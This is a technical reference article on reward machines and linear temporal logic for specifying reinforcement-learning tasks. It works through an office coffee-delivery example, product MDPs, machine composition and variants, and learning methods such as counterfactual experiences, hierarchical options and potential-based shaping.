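# Reward machines and temporal-logic task specifications

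## Rewards, policies and tasks that depend on history

Reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) are formal languages for specifying tasks to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A designer writes the task as a small finite state machine or a logical formula over events that software can detect, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". Software then turns the machine or formula into rewards. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Reward machines date from 2018 and come from reinforcement-learning research.

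Both languages are compositional, meaning that large tasks consist of smaller ones joined by fixed rules. This gives designers some reason to hope that an agent trained on certain tasks will also carry out new tasks made of the same parts, and do so predictably. The ordinary way of giving an agent a task can fail on a simple errand, and this failure shows what the languages add.

### The standard model

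Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write this reward as r(s, a, s′), a function of the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. The reward is called Markov because it doesn't depend on anything earlier.

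A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

G = E( r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … )

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. E is the average over chance in both the environment and the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes late rewards count for less than early ones, so the agent prefers short routes. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a γ of 0.94 in a grid world with a limit of 75 steps and 0.998 in a continuous world with a limit of 1,000. A reward fifty steps away keeps less than 5 per cent of its value at 0.94 and about 90 per cent at 0.998.

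### An errand that position alone cannot describe

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that moves up, down, left or right on a grid representing an office. The robot picks up coffee when it enters the cell with the coffee machine, hands it over when it enters the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to bring coffee to the office cell without ever stepping on a decoration. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

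Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through the coffee errand on a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high, where the state is just the robot's position. The robot starts at (4, 6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), then goes down through (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). The last move earns 1. If the robot skips the first two moves and goes straight down, its last move is still from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it arrives without coffee and should earn nothing. A function r(s, a, s′) can return only one number for that move. If the number is 1, the best policy skips the coffee because the direct route is shorter, and if it is 0, the robot has no reason to go to the office.

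Paying for the coffee separately does not help, as a little arithmetic shows. Take γ = 0.9. Let the coffee cell pay an amount c each time the robot enters it, and let the office pay 1 and end the run. Starting from (4, 6):

- walking straight to the office is worth 0.9;
- fetching coffee first is worth c + 0.729;
- shuttling for ever between (4, 6) and the coffee machine is worth c / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26c.

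Fetching coffee beats the direct walk only when c is above 0.171, but above that value shuttling beats fetching, so no value of c makes the intended route the best of the three. The policy is as much a problem as the reward. At (4, 6) the robot should go left before it has coffee and down afterwards, but a policy whose only input is position treats both cases the same.

The decoration rule needs memory too, since a robot that breaks a decoration and then delivers the coffee should earn nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore end the run, without reward, as soon as a decoration breaks.

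A reward that depends on earlier events is called non-Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi give more examples in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), such as closing a door after opening it, entering a restricted area only with prior permission, and serving coffee only after someone has asked for it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) explains that no reward in its setting can express certain tasks because reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

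### Adding the memory by hand

The obvious remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. If the state consists of the robot's position and a flag for "has coffee", the 108 positions become 216 states. Being at (4, 6) with coffee is then a different state from being there without it, with its own best action, and the reward is Markovian again. Brafman and colleagues describe the same step for a robot that should bring coffee on request, where the state records whether anyone has issued the command. They call the result an extended MDP and treat it as a well-known idea.

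Adding flags by hand is enough for one small task, but it becomes awkward as tasks grow in size and number. Each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags turn 108 positions into 110,592 states, and most solution methods slow down as the number of states grows. Someone must also decide, for every new task, which facts about the past matter. If they forget one, the agent learns the wrong behaviour without any error message. Brafman and colleagues therefore ask how to add as little as possible to the state while making the reward Markovian. Reward machines, and the automata that software builds from LTL formulas, supply the necessary memory mechanically from the task description.

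One hand-made flag is enough to make ordinary rewards work for the coffee errand, so the example does not prove that they are inadequate. Formal specifications need another justification, such as less handwork, faster learning, or better behaviour on tasks not seen in training.

### Propositions, labels and traces

A specification (a task in the form of a reward machine, a temporal-logic formula or an automaton) uses a vocabulary of propositions, which are named events or conditions that are true or false at each step. The office has eight: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked locations A, B, C and D. A labelling function gives the set of propositions that are true at each step. In the coordinates above, the move left from (4, 6) to (3, 6) produces the set {coffee}, and a move into an unmarked cell produces the empty set. Vaezipoor and colleagues compare the labelling function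 to a collection of event detectors. Its inputs vary slightly between authors. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the whole step (state, action, next state), while Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, use the state alone.

A run's trace is the sequence of these sets over the run. The successful run has the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the run without coffee has {}, {}, {office}. Parac and colleagues call a trace a goal trace if it completes the task, a dead-end trace if it ends the task in failure, and an incomplete trace otherwise. The run without coffee has an incomplete trace because the robot can still go back for the coffee. A run that hits a decoration has a dead-end trace.

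In this vocabulary, "coffee" is an event that is true only on the step when the robot enters the coffee machine's cell, whereas "has coffee" would be a lasting condition. If a designer builds a detector for "has coffee", the detector stores part of the task's history, so the specification has less to track.

A trace leaves out almost everything about a run, including the route. This is harmless only if runs with the same trace deserve the same reward. Parac and colleagues explicitly require that the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If a building has one machine for coffee and another for tea, but the only detector reports "drinks machine", no specification written in that vocabulary can require coffee rather than tea. Separately, real detectors also make errors.

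### Flat numeric rewards

In most applications somebody programs the reward function, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the agent usually gets it as a black box, which it can query for the current reward without seeing the structure the programmer had in mind. A flat numeric reward, in this sense, is one that reaches the learner only as numbers, without the rule that produced them.

Whether a reward is flat depends on what the learner receives, however complicated the task is. The coffee rule may be part of a long program with its own memory, but the reward is still flat if the learner receives only zeros and ones. An agent that also receives the reward machine can use the fact that the errand has two stages, and can practise walking to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

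A comparison between an agent that can read the task's rule and one that receives only a flat reward must separate the effect of memory from the effect of access to the rule. If the flat-reward agent has no memory, the experiment mostly measures that lack. Vaezipoor and colleagues avoid this with a baseline that ignores the LTL instruction but has a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. This baseline is still at a disadvantage, because the task changes from run to run and the agent cannot read which one it faces. Its results show how well an agent can do with a single policy for all tasks, which is not quite the same as how well a flat reward teaches any one of them.

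### What counts as predictable

The central question is whether the compositional structure of specifications makes an agent's behaviour on unseen combinations of tasks more predictable than a flat numeric reward does. Answering it requires a definition of "predictable" that can be tested experimentally.

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL specifications, measures both success and violation rates. The success rate is the share of runs that satisfy the specification, and the violation rate is the share that break a safety constraint. The remaining runs reach the time limit having done neither. In the office example, a robot that delivers the coffee counts as a success, one that steps on a vase counts as a violation, and one that is still wandering when time runs out counts as neither. Either rate can mislead on its own. For example, a robot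 that never moves has a violation rate of zero but never delivers the coffee.

Averages also hide variation between training seeds and between tasks. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training, and the same method with another seed yields a different policy. Guo and colleagues train with 5 seeds and Vaezipoor and colleagues with 30, and both test each seed on 100 runs. Jackermeier and colleagues state their objective as the probability of satisfying a task, averaged over a distribution of tasks. An average of 90 per cent may mean 90 per cent on every task, or perfect results on nine tasks and total failure on the tenth, which matters a lot to someone about to assign the tenth task.

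Predictable behaviour means a high success rate, a low violation rate, and little spread across seeds and tasks. All three are necessary. When Guo and colleagues tested the LTL2Action method on robot-arm specifications beyond its training range, its success rate was 0.00 with no spread, which is consistent but useless. Its violation rate was 0.53 ± 0.34 across seeds, so a designer could hardly have predicted how dangerous a given training run would be.

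Many papers report return instead of success and violation rates, but return is a poor substitute. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of +1 for satisfying the instruction and −1 for breaking it, so an average of 0.5 can come from 75 per cent successes and 25 per cent violations, or from 50 per cent successes and no violations. Discounting obscures these rates further because it shrinks rewards that arrive late. On their longest ordered tasks, one of their agents had an average total reward of 0.98 but a discounted return of 0.0088.

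### Kinds of novelty

Zero-shot means carrying out an unseen task with no further training. A task can be unseen in several ways, some much more demanding than others.

| What is new | An example in the office |
|---|---|
| A new sample from the training distribution | A two-stop errand of the usual sort that happened not to come up in training |
| A longer sequence | Six stops in a row, after training on at most three |
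| More parallel parts | Three separate lists of stops to complete, after training on at most two |
| A new conjunction of known propositions | Being at A while carrying the mail, after learning each separately |
| A new proposition | A printer, for which training had no word |
| A new environment | The same errand with moving obstacles, or with a different robot |

The split between the first three comes from Vaezipoor and colleagues. Their generator can produce more than 5 × 10³⁹ different ordered tasks, so a fresh sample is almost certainly new to the agent, though its size and shape are familiar. They then tested the agent out of distribution by raising the limits on task size. For tasks with things to avoid, they raised the maximum sequence length from 3 to 6 and the maximum number of parallel parts from 2 to 3. For tasks with ordering alone, they raised these limits from 5 to 15 and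 from 4 to 12.

*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) uses the same three-way split, and its results show why the split is worth keeping. In a grid world of letters, an agent with no access to the formula averaged a return of 0.988 on ordered tasks from the training distribution, presumably because it had learned to sweep across the letters until the right order came up. Its return fell to 0.048 on longer sequences and to 0.265 on tasks with more parallel parts. A high score on new samples from the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses its specification.

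A conjunction requires two propositions to be true at the same step, whereas two parallel tasks may finish at different times. In the 2025 version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier and colleagues observe that earlier methods treat each combination of true propositions as a separate goal, so what an agent has learned about the parts does not carry over. They designed their method so that an agent that can achieve "a" and "b" separately may also achieve the new conjunction "a and b".

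A new proposition is even harder, because the agent has no experience of it. Vaezipoor and colleagues keep the set of propositions fixed in their main experiments. They report that agents generalised to unseen propositions in preliminary tests with a different encoding of the symbols, but call for further work. Five years later, Guo and colleagues still list adaptation to unseen propositions as an underexplored problem.

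Testing in a new environment changes the world but keeps the specification the same. Whether an environment counts as new depends on what training already varied. SpecRLBench places its letters and coloured regions at random at the start of every run, in both training and testing, so a new layout alone is not unusual for these agents. The benchmark's 19 variants also introduce moving regions, a camera in place of distance sensors, a limited field of view, and robot bodies ranging from a simple point to a four-legged walker.

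## What a reward machine is and what it can express

A reward machine is a finite state machine that runs alongside the environment and supplies the memory that the coffee errand needs. After every step, it takes in the set of true propositions, moves to another machine state or stays where it is, and outputs the reward.

### The definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues first published the definition in 2018 and simplified it in the journal version of 2022. Given a set of propositions P, environment states S and actions A, a reward machine in the later version has five parts:

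- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the machine state in which every run starts;
- F, a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the run;
- δᵤ, the state-transition function, which takes a machine state and a set of true propositions and gives the next machine state (δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F, where 2^P is the collection of all subsets of P);
- δᵣ, the state-reward function, which assigns a reward function to each machine state in U (δᵣ: U → [S × A × S → ℝ]).

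This general machine therefore outputs an ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′), which gives a number for the step just taken. A simple reward machine outputs the number directly, based on the machine state and the true propositions (δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ). Every simple machine has an equivalent general one, because a reward function can check which propositions are true for a step and return the same number.

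Simple reward machines are enough for the office example, but the general form is useful when the reward depends on something the propositions don't capture. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, a simulated cheetah-like robot receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step that grows with the square of the forces at its joints. Those forces are real numbers, so a finite list of true-or-false events cannot represent them. The task has no end, and its machine has no terminal states.

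Parac and colleagues use a slightly different definition, with one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, both outcomes lead to terminal states, and only the reward for the transition into a terminal state distinguishes success from failure. Having separate accepting and rejecting states makes it easy to count successes and violations, and also matters when designers combine machines.

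### The coffee machine on two traces

The machine for the coffee errand has two non-terminal states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee fetched). The table below lists all its rules, where t stands for a terminal state.

| Machine state | Condition | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | decoration | t | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and not decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
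| u₁ | decoration | t | 0 |
| u₁ | office and not decoration | t | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The office has eight propositions, which allow 256 combinations of true and false, but each condition is a logical formula that covers many combinations.

The next table shows two runs. In the first, the robot takes the successful route from the previous section. In the second, it fetches the coffee but steps on a decoration two moves later.

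| Move | First run: true propositions | Machine state afterwards | Reward | Second run: true propositions | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {} | u₀ | – | {} | u₀ | – |
| 1 | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | {} | u₁ | 0 | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | {} | u₁ | 0 | {decoration} | t | 0 |
| 4 | {office} | t | 1 | run over | – | – |

A robot that walks straight to the office produces the trace {}, {}, {office}. The machine stays in u₀ throughout, because no rule for u₀ involves the office. The final move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) therefore earns 0, though the same move would earn 1 if the machine were in u₁.

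### The product MDP

The reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's position, but it becomes Markovian once the state also includes the machine state. The resulting product MDP has states ⟨s, u⟩, each pairing an environment state with a machine state, and keeps the environment's actions and discount factor. If action a takes the environment from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), the product moves from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with the same probability when u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), where L is the labelling function, and with probability zero for any other u′. The reward is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), or zero once the machine has reached a terminal state.

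These formulas use only the present step and the machine state u. The present step determines the label, and the label and u together determine the next machine state and, in a simple machine, the reward. Given the present step, earlier steps can therefore affect the reward only through u.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with its machine. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore work on the product and keep its usual guarantees, but the policy must receive the machine state u as well as the environment state s.

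For the coffee errand, the 108 positions and two non-terminal machine states give 216 pairs, the same number as with the hand-made "has coffee" flag. The reward machine also fixes the earlier problem with shuttling, because the intended route now has the highest value. With γ = 0.9 and a start at (4, 6), fetching coffee first is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, while shuttling to and from the coffee machine is worth nothing. Visiting the office first and then going back for the coffee takes eight moves, which lowers the value to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

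### What finite machines can express

A general machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward function, since δᵣ can assign that function to the state. For rewards that depend on history, machines are limited to regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Regular expressions describe the same sets with patterns built from single symbols by putting one after another, choosing between alternatives, and repeating any number of times. The successful coffee runs fit such a pattern: any number of steps with neither coffee nor decoration, then coffee, then any number of steps with neither office nor decoration, then the office. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine can express a history-dependent reward if a finite set of regular expressions can sort the histories by reward. This covers sequences, loops, conditional rules,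 interleaved subtasks and safety constraints.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without bound. Suppose a robot must visit A any number of times, then B once, then C exactly as often as it visited A. If the machine has ten states, at least two of the eleven possible counts from zero to ten visits to A must leave it in the same state, say three and seven. From there, one visit to B and three to C produce the same rewards in both cases, although the robot has completed the task only in the first case. A larger machine has the same problem at higher counts. A reward machine can count up to a fixed limit, but a higher limit requires more states.

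*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. This claim needs qualification, since a machine without terminal states can run forever, as the cheetah's does. But it must base each reward on a finite history, and no finite history can determine whether a robot will visit A infinitely often. On finite traces, reward machines are more expressive. For example, a two-state machine can reward every second coffee, which LTL cannot specify because it cannot express whether a count is even or odd.

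### Joining machines together

Suppose the robot should deliver coffee and then mail. The designer redirects the transition that successfully ends the coffee machine to the first state of the mail machine and leaves the decoration transitions unchanged. The result has 2 + 2 = 4 non-terminal states. To make the robot deliver coffee repeatedly, without end, the designer instead sends the coffee machine's successful transition back to u₀, which adds no states.

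Tasks that may proceed side by side require more states. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the parallel composition of two machines, whose states are all pairs (u₁, u₂) with one state from each machine. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) specifies that if both machines have a transition for an event, both move, and if only one does, the other stays in its current state. The reward is 1 when the composition first enters a pair in which both states are final.

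This definition treats every final state as a success. If a designer applied it without changes to two office machines whose final states include failure, stepping on a decoration would send both to a final state at the same time and earn a reward of 1. Parac and colleagues' separation of accepting and rejecting states prevents this, as long as only accepting states count as final and a rejection in either machine ends the run.

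A chain of n steps has n + 1 stages, counting the one where everything is done. When a task has several chains in parallel, the number of states is the product of their numbers of stages, because each combination of stages is a state. The one combination with all chains done is terminal. Toro Icarte and colleagues use several such tasks in a world of moving coloured balls. In one, the agent must touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, with the three pairs in any order relative to one another.

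| Task | Non-terminal states in a fixed sequence | Non-terminal states in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Two chains of two steps | 4 | 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 |
| Three chains of two steps | 6 | 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 |
| Two chains of three steps | 6 | 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 |
| Ten single steps | 10 | 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 |

The product MDP multiplies these numbers again by the number of environment states.

Multiplying the machines' state counts gives an upper limit on the number of states needed, because some combinations may be equivalent. Delivering coffee and delivering mail each take two steps, fetching the item and taking it to the office, so their parallel composition has eight non-terminal states. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine for the joint task has only four: nothing fetched, coffee fetched, mail fetched, and both fetched. A robot that has delivered the coffee but not fetched the mail must still get the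 mail and then go to the office, just like a robot that is still carrying the coffee. A designer can merge such states without changing the reward.

Merging equivalent states cannot prevent exponential growth in a reward machine when every subset of finished tasks leaves different work to do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) count 2^N states for N subtasks, one for each subset, and up to N! possible orders. In their box-collecting task on a 10 × 10 grid, ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes exceeded the available memory. Their translation procedure added to the problem by creating duplicate states for different orders that leave the same boxes.

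Researchers have proposed several variants of the reward machine for tasks with many subtasks. A numeric reward machine keeps a count, such as the number of boxes remaining, so it can be written with only a few states. Software must unfold it into an ordinary machine before an agent can learn from it, so it shortens the specification but not the machine the agent uses. An agenda machine labels each state with the subtasks still to do and merges states that have the same label. A coupled machine also splits the states by subtask, so the agent can learn one low-level policy for each, and the amount to learn at that level grows linearly with the number of subtasks.

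Fixing the order of subtasks makes the machine even simpler, but it can reduce the reward the agent earns. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) points out that a machine that requires a before b rules out the opposite order even where it is quicker. In the paper's tests on a crafting game, agents earned more reward with machines built from all the partially ordered plans for a goal than with machines built from a single plan.

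Composition provides a reward for an unseen combination of tasks, but not a policy. A designer who has correct machines for coffee and mail can derive a correct reward for the pair without any training. However, the derived machine has states that no earlier policy has received as input, and the construction does not specify what the agent should do in them. Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to learn a policy that generalises to unseen reward machines.

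### Counters and stacks

In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add a fixed number of counters to the machine. A transition can test whether each counter is zero and can add or subtract a fixed whole number. The task of visiting A, then B, then C as many times as A now needs only two non-terminal states and one counter. On the sequence A, A, B, C, C, the counter goes to 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the machine outputs a reward of 1 when the counter reaches zero. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any computer program.

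In their version of the office, the robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states however much mail there is, so its diagram stays small and easy to check, while an ordinary reward machine needs more states as the maximum amount of mail rises. But the learning problem still grows, because the agent's policy must take the counter values into account and the product MDP therefore includes them. If two counters can each run from 0 to 10, an office with 108 cells has 108 × 3 × 121 = 39,204 combinations of cell, automaton state and counter values.

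Bester and colleagues found that, on a counting task, their agents needed fewer steps of experience than agents with ordinary reward machines. Part of the difference comes from how the comparison was set up, because one automaton covered every value of N, while the ordinary approach needed a separate machine and policy for each.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest addition, giving the machine a single stack, a list that it can change only at the top. A machine with one stack is more powerful than a machine with one counter and less powerful than a machine with two. In the paper's main example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the path it came. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and removes the moves one by one on the way out.

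A stack that records a path of ten moves in four directions can have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different contents. But the agent needs only the latest remaining move to choose its next step, so Varricchione and colleagues also trained policies that receive just the top of the stack. These learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while policies with the full stack succeeded only in the smallest. In a separate delivery task, agents trained on four deliveries with a hierarchical algorithm eventually completed eight in testing. This is some evidence that a well-chosen summary of the machine's memory helps with longer tasks, although the events and the machine were the same in training and testing.

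### Time windows and measured signals

Ordinary reward machines can express time constraints such as "within ten seconds" or "for at least 300 steps" only by counting steps in their states. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks, so that rewards can depend on deadlines and delays, and gives the agent explicit actions for waiting.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the finite machine but use signal temporal logic to define richer events that drive it. This logic describes real-valued measurements over intervals of time. It gives each formula a robustness, a number that is positive when the formula holds and larger when the margin is wider. The robustness of "x is greater than b" is x − b, and the robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their two values. If a cart must be between −0.7 and −0.5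 and is at −0.55, the margins are 0.15 and 0.05, so the robustness is 0.05. A machine can change state when the robustness of a formula crosses a chosen threshold.

In a cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart must keep a pole upright while it moves to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The reward is 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart reaches A, and 10 in B. Some training runs ended with a policy that stayed on the left, collecting 2 per step for a total of around 800. The researchers then added a second machine with a time window, run in parallel, which ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this addition, all ten training runs reached totals of about 3,000. The first machine specified the task correctly but gave too much reward for a halfway stage, so a formal specification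 does not by itself protect against a badly chosen reward.

The time window also means that the product of the cart's state and the machine state is no longer fully Markovian, because whether the second machine ends the episode depends on hundreds of earlier steps that neither state records. An ordinary machine could restore the Markov property, but it would need at least 300 extra states for counting. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend using short windows for events and giving the policy the robustness values as additional inputs, but this experiment uses a long window.

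They also tested a task of fetching a key and opening a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with the machine averaged a reward of 0.98, against 0.20 for a standard agent. But the standard agent's results, from five training runs per setting, varied too much for a close comparison. It scored 0.18 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.97 on a 7 × 7 grid. It also lacked the machine state, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of memory from that of the temporal formulas.

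### Machines without a labelling function

All the machines described so far need someone to define the events. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the labelling function and write conditions directly on the environment state. In the office, the condition "coffee" becomes "x = 3 and y = 6". In a continuous environment, it might be "x is at least 3 and less than 4". For each machine state, conditions that lead to different successors must never hold at the same time, and every possible input must satisfy at least one condition. The product MDP then works as before.

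Krug and Neider point out that a simple machine cannot express some Markovian rewards without suitable labels. For example, it cannot reward reaching a particular cell if no proposition picks out that cell. One state therefore suffices for any Markovian reward in a general machine, whose reward functions have direct access to s, a and s′, but in a simple machine it suffices only when the labels are fine enough.

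In the experiments, symbolic and ordinary reward machines gave identical results from the same random seeds. This was expected, because the learning algorithm is the same once each formula has a matching label. The advantage of symbolic machines is that designers can use standard environments without writing event detectors.

However, symbolic conditions tie a reward machine more closely to one environment. If the coffee machine moves to another cell, a designer who uses symbolic conditions must change the coordinates in every reward machine that mentions coffee, while a designer who uses a labelling function only has to correct one detector. For a robot that sees through a camera, the environment state is an array of pixels, and a formula for "coffee" over raw pixels would be very hard to write.

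## How learning algorithms use the structure of a reward machine

A reward machine lists every stage of a task and every reward in advance. A learning algorithm can use the machine only as memory, or it can also use this information to learn from fewer moves. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed three methods for learning from fewer moves: replaying each move at every stage of the task, splitting the task into parts, and adding intermediate rewards. They compared all three with an ordinary algorithm that receives the machine state but doesn't otherwise use the machine.

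### Q-learning on the product MDP

The ordinary algorithm is Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate q(s, u, a) for every environment state s, machine state u and action a. The estimate stands for the expected discounted return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. When a move leads from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with reward r, the algorithm updates one entry:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α·[ r + γ·max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

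The maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards its target. If the step ends the run, the target is r. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some probability (0.1 in these experiments) it takes a random one. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every product state and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

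For the coffee errand, the table has 108 × 2 × 4 = 864 entries, and each move changes one of them. The robot gets its first reward only when it happens to find the coffee and then the office in the same run. Moves without coffee change only the entries for u₀, so a robot that has crossed the building hundreds of times without coffee must learn the way to the office again once it has some.

### Replaying each move for every machine state

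Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) avoids this waste. After each real move, the software runs the move's label through the machine from every machine state, not just the agent's current one. Each run gives a reward and a next machine state, which Q-learning uses to make its usual update. This adds two lines of code to the baseline.

Suppose all estimates are 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot has no coffee and moves down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4). CRM produces two experiences from this move:

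| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | New estimate for "down" at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | 0 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, coffee fetched (counterfactual) | 1 | t | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The baseline makes only the first update, which changes nothing. With CRM, the next time the robot moves down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, the estimate for making that move with coffee rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot gradually learns the route to the office before it has ever fetched coffee.

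Counterfactual experiences do not bias Q-learning, because the machine state does not affect how the environment behaves. The robot gets from (4, 5) to (4, 4) with the same probability whether or not it has coffee, so the real move is a fair sample for both machine states. The machine's rules then determine the reward and the next machine state exactly. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that Watkins and Dayan's 1992 convergence proof for Q-learning therefore also applies to CRM.

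This argument would fail if, for example, a robot slipped more often when carrying coffee and the environment state did not record whether it was carrying any. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) discusses environments whose behaviour changes between phases. In these environments, a move is a valid sample only for machine states in the same phase, so an agent that misjudges the phase updates a group of estimates with a sample from the wrong distribution.

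CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy, and so are two related algorithms that use neural networks, DQN and DDPG (which handles continuous actions).

An earlier algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, gave each machine state its own Q-function, so three office tasks with machines of 4, 4 and 5 states needed 13 functions. If the estimates are in a table, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an extra input. The two performed about equally well in a world of moving coloured balls, but CRM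 needed a network with three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64. CRM is easier to implement, because it only requires adding the extra experiences to the store the network learns from. Neither algorithm keeps the convergence guarantee when it uses neural networks.

### One sub-policy per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains one sub-policy, called an option, for each of the machine's transitions, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. The joint coffee and mail task has five useful options: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and going to the office with both. An option receives a bonus when it triggers its own transition, and the higher-level policy then chooses again. The higher-level policy learns from the machine's ordinary rewards and can learn, for example, to fetch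 the closer item first.

HRM often learns quickly because each option has a short task with its own reward, and all options learn from every move. But it can settle on a worse route, even with a table of estimates and unlimited training. The office map in the original papers has two coffee machines. The following distances are invented for illustration, with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 for fetching coffee:

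| Coffee machine | Moves to reach it | Moves from there to the office | Value to the coffee option | Value of the whole errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 3 | 9 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 |
| Farther | 5 | 3 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 |

The coffee option learns to use the nearer machine, although the whole errand then takes twelve moves rather than eight. The higher-level policy cannot correct this, because both coffee machines trigger the same transition from u₀ to u₁ and that transition has only one option. CRM avoids this problem because its estimate for fetching coffee includes the value of what follows. Policies for unseen tasks can be myopic in the same way.

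### Shaping the reward

A third method, potential-based shaping, gives the agent extra reward along the way. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each move. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The designer still has to find a useful potential, but in *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues compute one automatically from the reward machine.

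Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen, and calculate the best return v(u) from each state. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, delivery is one event away from u₁, so v(u₁) = 1, and two events away from u₀, so v(u₀) = 0.9. Terminal states have the value 0. They then set Φ = −v, and the journal paper uses the same sign. The table compares this with the opposite sign.

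| Move | Task reward | Shaped reward, Φ = −v | Shaped reward, Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting or walking without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Fetching coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting or walking with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delivering coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

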